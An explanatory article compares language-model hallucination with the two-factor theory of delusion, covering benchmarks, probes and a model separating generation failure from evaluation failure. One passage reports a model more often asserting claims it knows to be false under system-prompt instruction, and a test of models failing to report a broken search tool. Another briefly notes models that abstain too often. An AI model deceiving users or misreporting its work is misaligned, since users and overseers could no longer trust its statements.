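# Generation failure and evaluation failure in language model hallucination

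## What is a hallucination in a language model?

A language model is a computer program that produces text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. For example, in May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Kalai is the paper's first author and a researcher at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. ChatGPT, running the model GPT-4o, gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005. Meta's Llama 4 Scout gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. All three titles and years were wrong, and the dissertation dates from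 2001. None of the models had searched the web.

Someone who saw only one of these answers would have little reason to doubt it, because the titles suit a computer scientist and the universities are the kind where such dissertations are written. The problem becomes obvious only when the three answers are compared.

The word "hallucination" comes from psychiatry, where it means perceiving something that isn't there. Kalai and colleagues note that the machine version is fundamentally different. A chatbot that gives a wrong dissertation title has produced a false sentence without seeing or hearing anything. Understanding how that can happen requires a rough idea of how a chatbot produces any sentence.

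### How a model writes

A language model works with tokens, short pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. For example, after "Adam Kalai was born on", a date is much more likely to follow than a verb, so the model gives most of the probability to months and numerals. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end.

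No step in that loop requires checking whether the sentence is true. "March" is a good continuation of "born on" because dates follow those words, whoever the person is.

Engineers call this picking "sampling". The software usually draws a token at random, with likelier tokens drawn more often, so the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked another DeepSeek model, V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, and told it to reply only if it knew. The replies were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Answers to easy questions are much steadier, though not perfectly so. Rojas (2026) reports in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* that the best model scored 92.4% on a Google DeepMind test of how often models get easy questions right every time.

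Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination statistically, by what happens when a model learns to imitate a large body of text, rather than attributing it entirely to the generation loop. They point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time. A loop with no truth check can still produce true sentences nearly all the time if the probabilities are good enough.

Those probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across an enormous collection of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers (its parameters) to improve the predictions. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Shown one question from an exam paper, it may write the next question instead of an answer. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further, for instance on examples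 of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, often to reduce hallucinations. They can also teach it abstention, which means declining to answer, as in "I don't know that person's birthday."

Many recent models also reason before they answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with one of its models, states that these models can produce a long internal "chain of thought" before the reply, and that training teaches them to try different strategies and recognise mistakes. Asked about the dissertation, such a model might write down a title, note that it belongs to a conference paper, and then drop it. That title is a candidate, meaning an answer that the model could give or has drafted but has not yet stated or withheld. The model generates its reasoning through the same loop as its reply, so it can still fail to reject a bad candidate.

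### Confidence, hidden states and scores

Some answers come with a degree of confidence, either in words or as a probability. Calibration is how closely that confidence matches how often the answers are correct. If a model attaches 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers and about seventy are right, it is well calibrated at that level. A model can be well calibrated but uninformative, for example if it gives each day of the year an equal chance of being Kalai's birthday. Calibration alone also doesn't prevent hallucination, because a model can assign a low probability to "1 January" and still give that date without any warning.

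Researchers can also examine a model's internal computations. A model turns input text into probabilities through many rounds of arithmetic, called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called a hidden state. The token "Kalai" in the dissertation question has one hidden state at the first layer, another at the second, and so on. Nobody can interpret these lists by eye, but researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property from hidden states. They might collect the hidden states from a thousand answers that people have marked right or wrong, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and then test it on new answers.

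Researchers often evaluate a probe or other detector by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher score to a random hallucination than to a random correct answer. Suppose a detector gives two hallucinations suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers 0.6 and 0.1. The hallucination scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC measures how well the detector ranks answers, so someone still has to decide how high a score must be before the system blocks an answer.

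### Deception, misreading and missing support

A false statement is a hallucination only if the model presents it as fact, so fiction and openly flagged guesses don't count. Deliberate deception, where a model asserts something false despite having better information, doesn't count either.

One model can show both faults. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it had to answer from memory. As a result, it gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, which are hallucinations. Mythos 5.1 also complied more often with system prompts (the standing instructions a business gives a chatbot) that asked it to assert claims it "knows to be false", where it judged the harm to be low, and better recall would not fix this second problem.

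OpenAI likewise tests for deception separately from factual error. In one test, the task requires a web search but the search tool is broken, and evaluators count how often the model's final message fails to mention this. Deception and factual error can be hard to tell apart from the output alone, because either could produce the same false sentence.

Misreading a supplied document is a different kind of error, because the right answer is in the text. A chatbot might, for example, give the wrong signing date for a contract the user has pasted in. Researchers often call an error that contradicts the user's own text "intrinsic", and one that contradicts the training data or the outside world "extrinsic". Kalai and colleagues give an intrinsic example in which DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although there is only one. The dissertation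 titles are extrinsic errors. Errors of this kind, where the model has only its training to go on, raise the question of what information it had and how it used it.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) defines a hallucination as a claim supported by neither what the model learned in training nor the documents it has been given. This usually agrees with the definition of a hallucination as a false claim. The two definitions differ on a lucky guess, which is true but unsupported, and on a popular myth the model learned from its training text, which is false but in a sense supported. *HalluHard* also treats faulty reasoning, such as an arithmetic error, as a separate kind of failure. Because definitions vary, two benchmarks can both report a "hallucination rate" but count different things.

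### How often it happens

HalluHard is a deliberately difficult test with 950 opening questions on legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asks two follow-up questions in each conversation. Except in programming, the model under test must cite a source for its factual claims. An automated judge then picks out individual claims, finds the cited sources, reads them in full where it can, and marks a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. For programming, the judge assesses each response as a whole, checking for problems such as invented software packages.

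Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest rate, 30.2%, compared with 60.0% without search. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, had a rate of 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These models date from around the end of 2025, and their makers have since released stronger ones.

Search was much better at fixing bad references than at fixing content that the cited source doesn't support. On the research questions, it cut the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still had unsupported content. Fan and colleagues give the example of a claim that SimpleQA, a well-known set of factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper cited for this claim is real, but it requires the questions to have answers that do not change over time.

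Reasoning helped only some models. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with a little, 33.5% at the medium setting and 25.7% at the highest. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had nearly the same average rate.

The judge agreed with human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the two humans agreed with each other on 92.5%, so it is decent but adds some noise. The difficulty of the questions is a bigger reason for caution. Hallucination rates depend on it, so there isn't really a single figure for how often models hallucinate. On LongFact, an older test of long answers about well-documented topics, Fan and colleagues put the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 family at around 1%, even without web search.

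OpenAI's testing has a similar limit. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company warns that error rates on such conversations should be much higher than in everyday use. The launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, also lists an "internal hallucination benchmark" on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. This benchmark appears to count misleading claims about the model's own capabilities, so it is weak evidence of how often either model gets facts such as dissertation titles or birthdays wrong.

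More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which tests factual recall across business, law, health, software and other fields. Its main score rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and counts abstentions as zero, so 100 is perfect and 0 means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the best models scored only slightly above 0 (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The leader is now Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 67. Questions that had become too easy have since been removed, which lowered most models' scores, so the change in questions can't explain the gain.

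The same benchmark has a separate hallucination rate, which is the share of questions a model answered wrongly out of those it did not get right, including abstentions and partial answers. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 have the lowest rate, 4%. Fable 5.2 has the best overall score but a hallucination rate of about 57%. It got 79% of all questions right, and its net score of 67 implies that it got about 12% wrong, which leaves roughly 9% where it abstained or answered in part. The rate is therefore 12 out of 21. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards judging by its name, has the third-lowest rate, 8%. A model can get a low rate by abstaining on the questions it would otherwise get wrong, or just by declining most questions.

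A count of false answers therefore mixes what a model can recall with what it accepts when recall fails. The dissertation test has the same ambiguity. Perhaps the invented title came up as a candidate and the true one never did. That would be a generation failure, in which a model proposes a false candidate or never proposes the true one. But ChatGPT could still have replied "I don't know". Stating the invented title instead points to an evaluation failure, in which a model accepts and states a false candidate that it should have rejected. Some psychologists' two-factor account of human delusions makes a similar distinction between what brings a strange idea to mind and what stops the person from rejecting it.

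## What is the two-factor account of delusion, and does it hold for people?

A delusion is, roughly, a belief that a person holds firmly despite strong evidence against it. Some patients have many unrelated delusions. The mathematician John Nash, who was diagnosed with schizophrenia, believed that he would become Emperor of Antarctica and that he was the left foot of God. Other patients have only one delusion, or a few on a single theme, and otherwise seem to think normally. Psychologists call these delusions monothematic, and the two-factor account is mainly a theory about them.

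Coltheart, Langdon and McKay (2011), in *Delusional Belief*, ask what brought the idea behind any such delusion to the patient's mind, and why the patient went on to believe it when the idea is usually bizarre and so much evidence counts against it. The first factor is whatever brought the idea to mind. It differs from one delusion to the next because it determines what the delusion is about. The second factor is whatever stopped the patient from rejecting the idea. They take this to be the same in every case, an impairment in how the patient evaluates beliefs.

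### How a wife becomes an impostor

The main example for the two-factor account is the Capgras delusion, in which a patient believes that a lookalike has replaced someone close to them, often a husband or wife.

Seeing a familiar face normally has two effects. The viewer recognises who it is, and the autonomic nervous system, which controls bodily reactions such as sweating, responds more strongly than it does to a stranger's face. The response is small, but researchers can measure it with electrodes because sweat makes skin conduct electricity better.

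Now suppose that a stroke cuts the connection between these two systems in a married man's brain. He comes home and sees his wife. He recognises her face as well as ever, but his body doesn't react as it used to. His mind starts looking for an explanation, even if he isn't aware that the reaction is missing. The obvious explanation is that this woman is a stranger, since a stranger wouldn't cause the reaction. So the thought occurs to him that she isn't his wife.

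Coltheart and colleagues regard this as legitimate reasoning, of the kind the philosopher C. S. Peirce called abduction. Someone observes a surprising fact, sees that a hypothesis would make it unsurprising, and so has a reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis can be wildly implausible at this point, since it only has to explain the surprising fact. Plausibility matters next, when the man decides whether to believe it. His wife protests and knows details of his past that a stranger couldn't know, and his friends and doctors all tell him who she is. Most people would drop the idea, but a Capgras patient accepts it.

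The evidence for the missing reaction comes from a few small studies. In 1997, Hadyn Ellis, Andrew Young and colleagues showed famous and unfamiliar faces to five Capgras patients, to healthy people, and to psychiatric patients whose delusions did not involve mistaken identity. Both comparison groups had stronger skin responses to the famous faces. The Capgras patients did not, although they recognised every famous face. Their skin responses were not weak in general, so recognition and skin response both seemed to work, and the fault appeared to lie in the link between them. A second team got the same result that year. In 2007 a third team found it with photographs of the patient's own family, which is a better test because Capgras patients have delusions about their relatives.

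Ellis and Young suggested that Capgras is a sort of reverse prosopagnosia, the condition in which people can't tell whose face they are looking at. *A Mental Files Approach to Delusional Misidentification* (2015) explains that some people with prosopagnosia still sweat more at familiar faces that they can't identify.

### The patients who should have been deluded

So far this theory has only one factor. The psychologist Brendan Maher proposed a similar theory in the 1970s, in which a delusion is a normal attempt to explain an abnormal experience. If the abnormal experience were enough to cause the delusion, anyone who lost the bodily response to familiar faces should develop Capgras.

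Tranel, Damasio and Damasio (1995), in *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition*, described four people with damage on both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the front of the brain. They recognised familiar faces normally, but their skin responses did not distinguish those faces from unfamiliar ones. On this measure they resembled the five Capgras patients, but none of the four believed that an impostor had replaced anybody.

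Bortolotti and Miyazono (2015), in *Recent Work on the Nature and Development of Delusions*, present this contrast as the main argument for a second factor. Coltheart and colleagues prefer to treat the missing response as the source of the idea and to add a second impairment, in evaluating beliefs, which the Capgras patients have and the four frontal patients don't. If the missing response had nothing to do with Capgras, it would be an odd coincidence that people who think a loved one is a stranger lack a response that loved ones normally produce and strangers don't.

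Nine people, tested by different teams for different purposes, are limited evidence for this argument. But Coltheart and colleagues extend it to other monothematic delusions, each time looking for people who have the same strange experience without the strange belief.

| Delusion | What may bring the idea to mind | People with a similar impairment but no delusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cotard: "I am dead" | The body no longer responds to anything | Patients with pure autonomic failure |
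| Frégoli: "People I know are following me in disguise" | The body responds to strangers as if it knew them | A patient who experienced strangers' faces as highly familiar |
| Mirrored-self misidentification: "That's not me in the mirror" | The patient treats mirrors as windows, or can't process faces properly | Other patients with either problem |
| Somatoparaphrenia: "This arm isn't mine" | The left arm is paralysed | Many patients with left-sided paralysis |

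Some of these cases are better supported than others. One man with the mirror delusion, known as TH, seemed to take mirrors for windows. When someone held an object over his shoulder so that he could see it only in the mirror, he tried to touch it by reaching into or around the glass. Coltheart and colleagues call their explanation of Cotard and Frégoli largely speculative, because researchers had not yet tested whether these patients have the proposed bodily responses.

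### Where the second factor might be in the brain

Coltheart and colleagues link the second factor to the right lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the front of the brain. Some of the evidence is that patients with these delusions often have damage on the right side of the brain. Sullivan-Bissett (2020) rejects the two-factor account, but *Unimpaired Abduction to Alien Abduction* cites a survey of 22 delusional patients with detectable brain damage as part of the support for it.

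Doctors sometimes put cold water in a patient's left ear to test the balance system. When they do this to people who deny that their paralysed left arm is theirs, the delusion can disappear for some hours before returning. Brain imaging shows that the procedure activates the right hemisphere, including, in one study, the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex (the upper part of the lateral region). Coltheart and colleagues infer that the cold water temporarily boosts a weakened system for evaluating beliefs. That is a reasonable guess, but the water also stimulates much else in the right hemisphere, and it might change how the arm feels, which would be an effect on the first factor.

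If the water works the way they think, the second factor can't be a complete loss of the ability to evaluate beliefs, since there would be nothing left to boost. This helps answer the objection that someone with poor belief evaluation should end up with dozens of delusions, since odd ideas occur to everyone. Coltheart and colleagues reply that people with a weakened ability can still reject odd ideas that come and go. But the Capgras patient's idea comes back every time he sees his wife, and he would need a fully working ability to keep rejecting it. They have less of an answer for why Capgras patients rarely take mere acquaintances for impostors. They suggest that the missing response may have to be a large one before the thought of an impostor arises.

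### Putting numbers on the impostor

The phrase "impaired belief evaluation" is vague. In 2010 Coltheart, Peter Menzies and John Sutton tried to make it more precise with Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. In *Delusional Inference* (2012), McKay sets out their calculation and then criticises it.

The rule uses two numbers for each hypothesis. The prior is how probable the hypothesis was before the evidence, and the likelihood is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis and comparing the results gives the posterior, which is how probable each hypothesis is now.

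For the man looking at his wife, the 2010 paper gives the stranger hypothesis a prior of 0.01 and the wife hypothesis 0.99. If she is a stranger, a recognisable face with no bodily response is almost certain (0.999). If she is his wife, it is very unlikely (0.001). The products are:

- stranger: 0.01 × 0.999 = 0.00999
- wife: 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00099

The stranger hypothesis comes out about ten times as probable, with a posterior of 0.91. With these numbers, it is rational for the man to believe at first that the woman is a stranger. His reasoning goes wrong later, when he learns that trusted friends think she is his wife, that her ring is engraved with his wife's initials, and that she remembers things only his wife could. The four frontal patients would take in such evidence and give up the impostor idea, but the Capgras patient can't. On this version of the theory, that inability is the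 second factor.

McKay, who had co-written *Delusional Belief*, finds three problems with this. He considers the timing problem the most damaging. A patient who can't use new evidence to revise beliefs couldn't have acquired the impostor belief, because the missing response was new evidence. The second impairment would have to begin after the man adopts the belief but before his friends can talk him out of it. McKay also doubts that the frontal patients ever believed in impostors, even briefly, and Coltheart and his co-authors admitted that they knew of no evidence that they had.

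The prior of 0.01 is also too high, since it means that a man who sees his wife once a day expects to find a stranger in her place more than three times a year. McKay tries 0.00027 instead, or about once in ten years, which is still very high. With the same likelihoods, the posterior for the stranger hypothesis falls to 0.21, and a rational man concludes that she is his wife.

McKay therefore moves the fault to an earlier point. On his account, deluded patients give too much weight to how well an idea explains their experience and too little to how improbable it was to begin with. He calls this a bias towards explanatory adequacy, and models it by shifting each prior part of the way towards an even split between the hypotheses:

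adjusted prior = prior + *x* × (1/*n* − prior)

Here *n* is the number of hypotheses and *x* is the strength of the bias. When *x* is 0, the person follows Bayes' theorem exactly, and as *x* approaches 1, the priors stop mattering. With two hypotheses and an *x* of 0.02, the prior for the stranger rises from 0.00027 to about 0.0103, and the posterior goes back up to 0.91.

That adjusted prior is almost exactly the 0.01 that McKay had called astonishingly high. The two models reach the same answer by nearly the same arithmetic, but they differ on where the 0.01 comes from. In the 2010 version the man starts with it, as any healthy person supposedly would, while in McKay's version it results from a bias that healthy people don't have. This removes the timing problem. It also means the frontal patients need not go through a spell of delusion, since without the bias they would never accept the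 idea. The bias is so powerful that someone who started out thinking an impostor was a one-in-a-million possibility would still end up giving it a probability of about 0.91. But McKay chose 0.02 as an illustration and did not measure it in patients, so the model shows only that a small bias could produce a delusion.

### Eight steps from surprise to belief

In a 2014 online exchange, Coltheart described the frontal patients more cautiously than the 2010 paper had. He suggested that the thought of an impostor crosses their minds and they discount it. He called this the simplest position available, given that nothing ruled it out.

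In 2021 Coltheart and the philosopher Martin Davies published a more detailed account of how anyone gets from a surprise to a new belief. It builds on Peirce's idea of abduction and has eight steps. A person observes something unexpected (step 1), and a hypothesis comes to mind (step 2). The person considers whether it would explain the observation (step 3) and whether it is worth pursuing (step 4). Evaluation starts at step 5, when the person works out what else should be true if the hypothesis is correct. The person then tests those predictions (step 6), which may only involve looking around or remembering something. Finally, the person judges the hypothesis in light of the results (step 7) and adopts it as a belief (step 8).

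In later work, Coltheart and Davies placed the fault in delusion at step 7. A Capgras patient might agree that a stranger wouldn't know where he and his wife spent their honeymoon, hear the woman in front of him describe the hotel, and still believe she is a stranger. Real patients reason like this. Bortolotti and Miyazono mention a young woman with the Cotard delusion who accepted that dead people don't usually move or talk, and that she was doing both, but maintained she was dead.

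The eight steps make the second factor easier to test than calling it a general "impairment of belief evaluation" does. They also separate it from McKay's version, in which patients neglect how improbable the idea was from the start. A patient who fails at step 7 could judge that improbability correctly and still keep believing the idea when its predictions fail.

### The trouble with the frontal patients

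Corlett (2019) challenged the argument from the four frontal patients, noting that another publication describes the same patients' injuries more fully. They lacked skin responses to psychologically significant things in general, not just to familiar faces. Some also had damage well outside the ventromedial region. According to Corlett, half had damage to the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the area that two-factor theorists had proposed for belief evaluation. If the theory were right about that area, those patients should have had both factors, and therefore the delusion.

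McKay replied that two-factor theorists had already known about the wider loss of response and had described it in 2000. Corlett thought this made matters worse, because they had kept using unsuitable patients for another 19 years. McKay added that the two objections don't reinforce each other. If the frontal patients never had the first factor, nobody should expect them to be deluded, whatever the state of their dorsolateral cortex.

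Corlett's point about the general loss of response is more serious. The comparison only works if both groups have the same strange experience, and a man whose body responds to nothing emotionally significant may not find his wife in particular strange. Coltheart and colleagues themselves say that a complete loss of bodily response should suggest a different idea, "I am dead." The four patients are therefore weaker evidence for a second factor than the textbook argument implies, though the parallel cases in other delusions don't depend on them.

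The evidence from damage to the dorsolateral cortex mostly challenges the claim about location. Coltheart and colleagues wrote in 2011 that evaluating beliefs involves a circuit of several regions, only one of which may be in the right lateral prefrontal cortex. Corlett accepts that being wrong about that location wouldn't refute the theory, but wants its supporters to stop mentioning the area and work out where, how and when the brain evaluates beliefs.

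Corlett also objected to the theory's logic. To show that the two factors are independent, Corlett argued, two-factor theorists would need a Capgras patient with impaired belief evaluation but no perceptual problem. Such a patient would refute the theory, because they would have the delusion with only one factor. Nie (2019), in *Challenges or misunderstandings?*, replies that the two-factor argument doesn't need such a patient, only people who have the first factor without the delusion. McKay had compared Corlett's demand to asking for a patient with measles who has never been exposed to the virus.

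Nie also distinguishes the theory's central claim from the argument based on the frontal patients. The central claim is only that two conceptually distinct factors contribute to a delusion, which could be true even if the two always occurred together or one helped to cause the other. This distinction protects the theory from Corlett's objection, but if no patient ever had one factor without the other, it would be very hard to show that there were two.

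### One fault in prediction

Corlett's own theory centres on a single fault in how the brain handles prediction errors. A prediction error is a mismatch between what the brain expects and what happens, and it normally triggers learning. If the brain produces these errors at the wrong moments, or treats trivial ones as important, ordinary events start to seem significant. Bortolotti and Miyazono give the example of someone who is struck by the colours of the doors on a street, wonders whether there is a reason for the pattern, and may then come to believe that it carries a secret message.

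In the main experiment, from 2007, Corlett and colleagues asked patients with delusions and healthy volunteers to learn which foods went with allergic reactions, and scanned their brains as later trials confirmed or broke the pattern. In the healthy group, part of the right prefrontal cortex responded much more when the pattern broke. In the patients, the difference was far smaller, as if both kinds of trial were surprising, and the worse a patient's delusions were, the smaller the difference.

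Prediction-error theorists conclude that a single fault disturbs both experience and belief, so there is no need for a separate fault in each. They add that beliefs can influence perception, so damage to belief evaluation might produce the strange experience as well as the failure to reject the strange idea. Nie answers that the two-factor theory is compatible with beliefs influencing perception.

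Bortolotti and Miyazono doubt that the prediction-error theory can explain Capgras delusion without a second factor, because it still has to explain why the frontal patients aren't deluded. Corlett's criticism of the evidence from those patients has since weakened this objection somewhat. Bortolotti and Miyazono think combining the theories is more promising. McKay does this by treating excess prediction error as the cause of the bias in his account. The first factor produces a signal that something is wrong, and the second amplifies it.

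Coltheart combines them differently. He says that the first factor causes the prediction error and that the system for detecting such errors works normally in these patients. This is hard to reconcile with McKay's proposal, and Corlett has reason to complain that two-factor theorists are unclear about which factor the brain scans are supposed to measure. However, the patients scanned had psychotic illnesses rather than a single delusion after a brain injury, so the results don't bear directly on the patients for whom Coltheart designed his theory. Corlett has offered to test patients of that kind jointly with any two-factor theorist who has access to them, with both sides registering their predictions in advance.

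### A strange experience and ordinary reasoning

Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2024) defend Maher's one-factor theory in *Revisiting Maher’s One-Factor Theory of Delusion, Again*, arguing that its opponents have misread it. Both sides use "factor" to mean a departure from what is normal. The one-factor theorist says that a strange experience is the only such departure, not that it is enough by itself. Within the normal range, some people trust their own experience over what others tell them, and some are quicker to suspect a plot. Two people could therefore have the same strange experience and come to different beliefs without anything being wrong with how either reasons.

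If so, the frontal patients are no embarrassment, because the theory never predicted that everyone with the experience would become deluded.

Sullivan-Bissett's best example is the belief that aliens have abducted you. People who hold it have often woken up unable to move, terrified, and sensing a presence in the room. These are symptoms of sleep paralysis. In a survey of 870 university students, 22.5% had experienced it with hallucinations, and presumably very few of them concluded that aliens were responsible. Studies of people who believe they were abducted have found no convincing evidence that serious mental illness is more common among them than in the general population.

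Coltheart and colleagues had also discussed alien abduction, and suggested that the second factor in this case might be a readiness to accept "New Age" ideas such as astral projection. Many people have this readiness to some degree. Sullivan-Bissett objects that this gives up what was distinctive about the theory, because the second factor is now either an impairment or an ordinary habit of mind, depending on the delusion, and a one-factor theorist can accept the ordinary habit. Coltheart responded by denying that the habit is so ordinary. He said in 2014 that a belief system like that "doesn't sound very healthy to me", even if the person has no brain damage.

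Two-factor theorists could settle the matter by showing that deluded patients reason in ways clearly outside the normal range. The best-known attempt uses two jars of coloured beads, one with 85 red and 15 yellow and one with the reverse. The experimenter draws beads from one jar until the participant decides which jar it is. In a 1988 study, deluded patients decided sooner than other people, nearly half of them after one bead. If both jars are equally likely at the start, one red bead already makes the mostly red jar 85% probable, so deciding that early may not be jumping to conclusions. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof cite the suggestion that healthy participants are the ones who misjudge such tasks, by being too cautious.

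They also see a tension in the idea that deluded patients both jump to conclusions and ignore evidence against their beliefs. If one odd experience makes a man abandon his long-held belief that a woman is his wife, he ought to abandon the belief that she is an impostor just as fast when his doctor contradicts it. McKay's model suggests a partial answer, since the response is missing every time he meets her and an explanation that fits its absence stays appealing. But McKay's formula doesn't show why the patient should feel a greater need to explain the missing response than to explain everything his friends and family tell him.

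Sullivan-Bissett argues that the brain damage many of these patients have doesn't by itself prove that their reasoning is abnormal. An injury might make someone a little more credulous but still leave them within the range found among healthy people. *Conspiracy Beliefs and Monothematic Delusions* (Ichino and Sullivan-Bissett, 2024) makes a similar argument about people without brain injuries. Believers in conspiracy theories can hold bizarre ideas and dismiss all evidence against them, yet most psychologists explain this through ordinary biases.

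Nie has replied to the one-factor theorists that a Capgras patient has much better explanations available, such as "I am ill", and that a strange experience can't explain why he prefers the impostor explanation. Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof answer that people often choose a worse explanation over a better one, especially when the better one is frightening. They concede that deluded patients might do this more extremely than other people, but know of no evidence that they do.

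Both sides accept that a person can have the strange idea without believing it, and that whether they believe it depends on something in how they weigh it. Finding out whether that something is a fault or one end of normal variation would require directly comparing how Capgras patients and healthy people respond to evidence against their beliefs. That would be hard to do because Capgras patients are so rare that the key study of their skin responses had only five.

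## How would the two factors appear in a language model?

In the Capgras delusion, the first factor brings the impostor idea to mind and the second stops the patient from rejecting it. In a language model, the first factor would be whatever makes it propose a false answer, and the second would be whatever lets it state that answer as fact. A model that drafts an invented dissertation title and then drops it would have only the first factor, like the four patients with frontal damage who lacked the usual bodily response to familiar faces but didn't believe in impostors.

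The candidate is easy to see when a model writes it down while reasoning. A model that answers directly produces no separate draft, so "candidate" means the answer it would give if it had to answer.

*The Generative Adversarial Brain* (Gershman, 2019) makes a similar comparison in the other direction, from machines to people. It draws on a machine-learning method that trains two networks against each other. A generator produces imitations of real data, such as photographs, and a discriminator classifies data as real or imitation. If the brain works in a similar way, a delusion needs a faulty generator to produce the odd content and a faulty discriminator to classify it as real. Gershman calls the psychological part of the paper "rampantly speculative", but it suggests that a faulty discriminator could lead to a faulty generator, because the generator learns from the discriminator's output.

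### Putting numbers on the two factors

Suppose a model comes up with one candidate for each question it gets. Three numbers then determine what its users see:

- *g* is the chance that a candidate is false.
- *m* is the false acceptance rate, the share of false candidates that the check lets through.
- *f* is the false rejection rate, the share of true candidates that the check wrongly turns away.

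A false answer requires a false candidate and a check that misses it, so the model states falsehoods at a rate of *gm*. It gives true answers at a rate of (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*). The share of its statements that are false is therefore

*gm* / (*gm* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *f*))

If *g* = 0.4, *m* = 0.5 and *f* = 0.1, then 40 out of 100 candidates are false, and 20 of those pass the check. The check rejects 6 of the 60 true candidates, so 54 pass. The remaining 26 questions get no answer.

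| | False answers | True answers | No answer | Share of answers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 20% | 54% | 26% | 27% |
| *g* halved to 0.2 | 10% | 72% | 18% | 12% |
| *m* halved to 0.25 | 10% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

Halving either factor prevents the same number of false answers, but only a better generator replaces false candidates with true ones. A better check makes the model abstain when it would otherwise have given a false answer.

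The false rejection rate matters because a check can reduce false answers even if it can't tell true candidates from false ones. A check that rejects half of all candidates at random has *m* and *f* both equal to 0.5. False answers stay at 20%, as in the original example, but true answers fall to 30%. Of the answers the model still gives, 40% are false, the same share as with no check.

### What the benchmarks measure

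Published benchmarks report some of these quantities under other names. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reports wrong answers as a share of all questions, which is *gm*, and as a share of the questions the model answered, which is the longer formula. The hallucination rate in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is closer to *m*. It divides wrong answers by all the questions the model failed to get right, so it equals *m* only if the model never withholds a true answer. In the example above, it would be 20 out of 46, or 43%, while *m* is 50%.

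Counts of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions are not enough to determine *g*, *m* and *f*. The 20–54–26 split would also fit a model with *g* = 0.2, *m* = 1 and *f* = 0.325. That model produces half as many false candidates, but its check accepts all of them and rejects about a third of the true ones. Researchers could tell the two models apart by asking the same questions again and forbidding abstention. This would show roughly which answers each model had withheld, assuming that its forced answers are the same as the withheld ones.

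*KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a structured database of facts, includes two small, older models that differ mainly in how often they abstain instead of giving a wrong answer. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described the subject of the question correctly 38.8% of the time, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained far more often. If neither model withheld answers that would have been right, both had a *g* of about 0.61, while *m* was 0.49 for Llama and 0.96 for Gemma. Llama and Gemma would then resemble a frontal patient and a Capgras patient, respectively, who share the first factor but differ in the second.

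Models can also abstain too often. Three other models, GPT-oss-20B, GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4, declined between 49% and 56% of the questions, and *KGHaluBench* warns that this can severely limit a model's usefulness. The abstention rate can't show whether they were too cautious, because that depends on how many of the withheld answers were true.

### Three ways for a check to fail

One possible cause of a high false acceptance rate is that the model lacks the information to judge the candidate. The model may process a myth that appeared thousands of times in its training text just as it processes a fact that appeared equally often. If so, no method that uses the model alone should be able to separate its true answers from its false ones. Asking the model to judge its own answer would do no better than guessing, and a probe of its hidden states would have an AUROC near 0.5. An outside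 source, such as a web search, would still expose the error. These negative results would not be conclusive, because a better probe might find a difference between the true and false answers.

In other cases the model could judge the candidate, but nothing in the process of answering makes it do so. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trick question that catches people in this way, which asks how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many people say two, although they know that it was Noah, and chatbots can make the same mistake.

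If no check runs, a model should state a falsehood when asked for an answer but reject it when asked whether it is true. *PhantomBench* (2026) found a gap of this sort by asking models about concepts that don't exist. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Overall hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. The models that abstained most on fake concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of their advantage came with a higher *f*.

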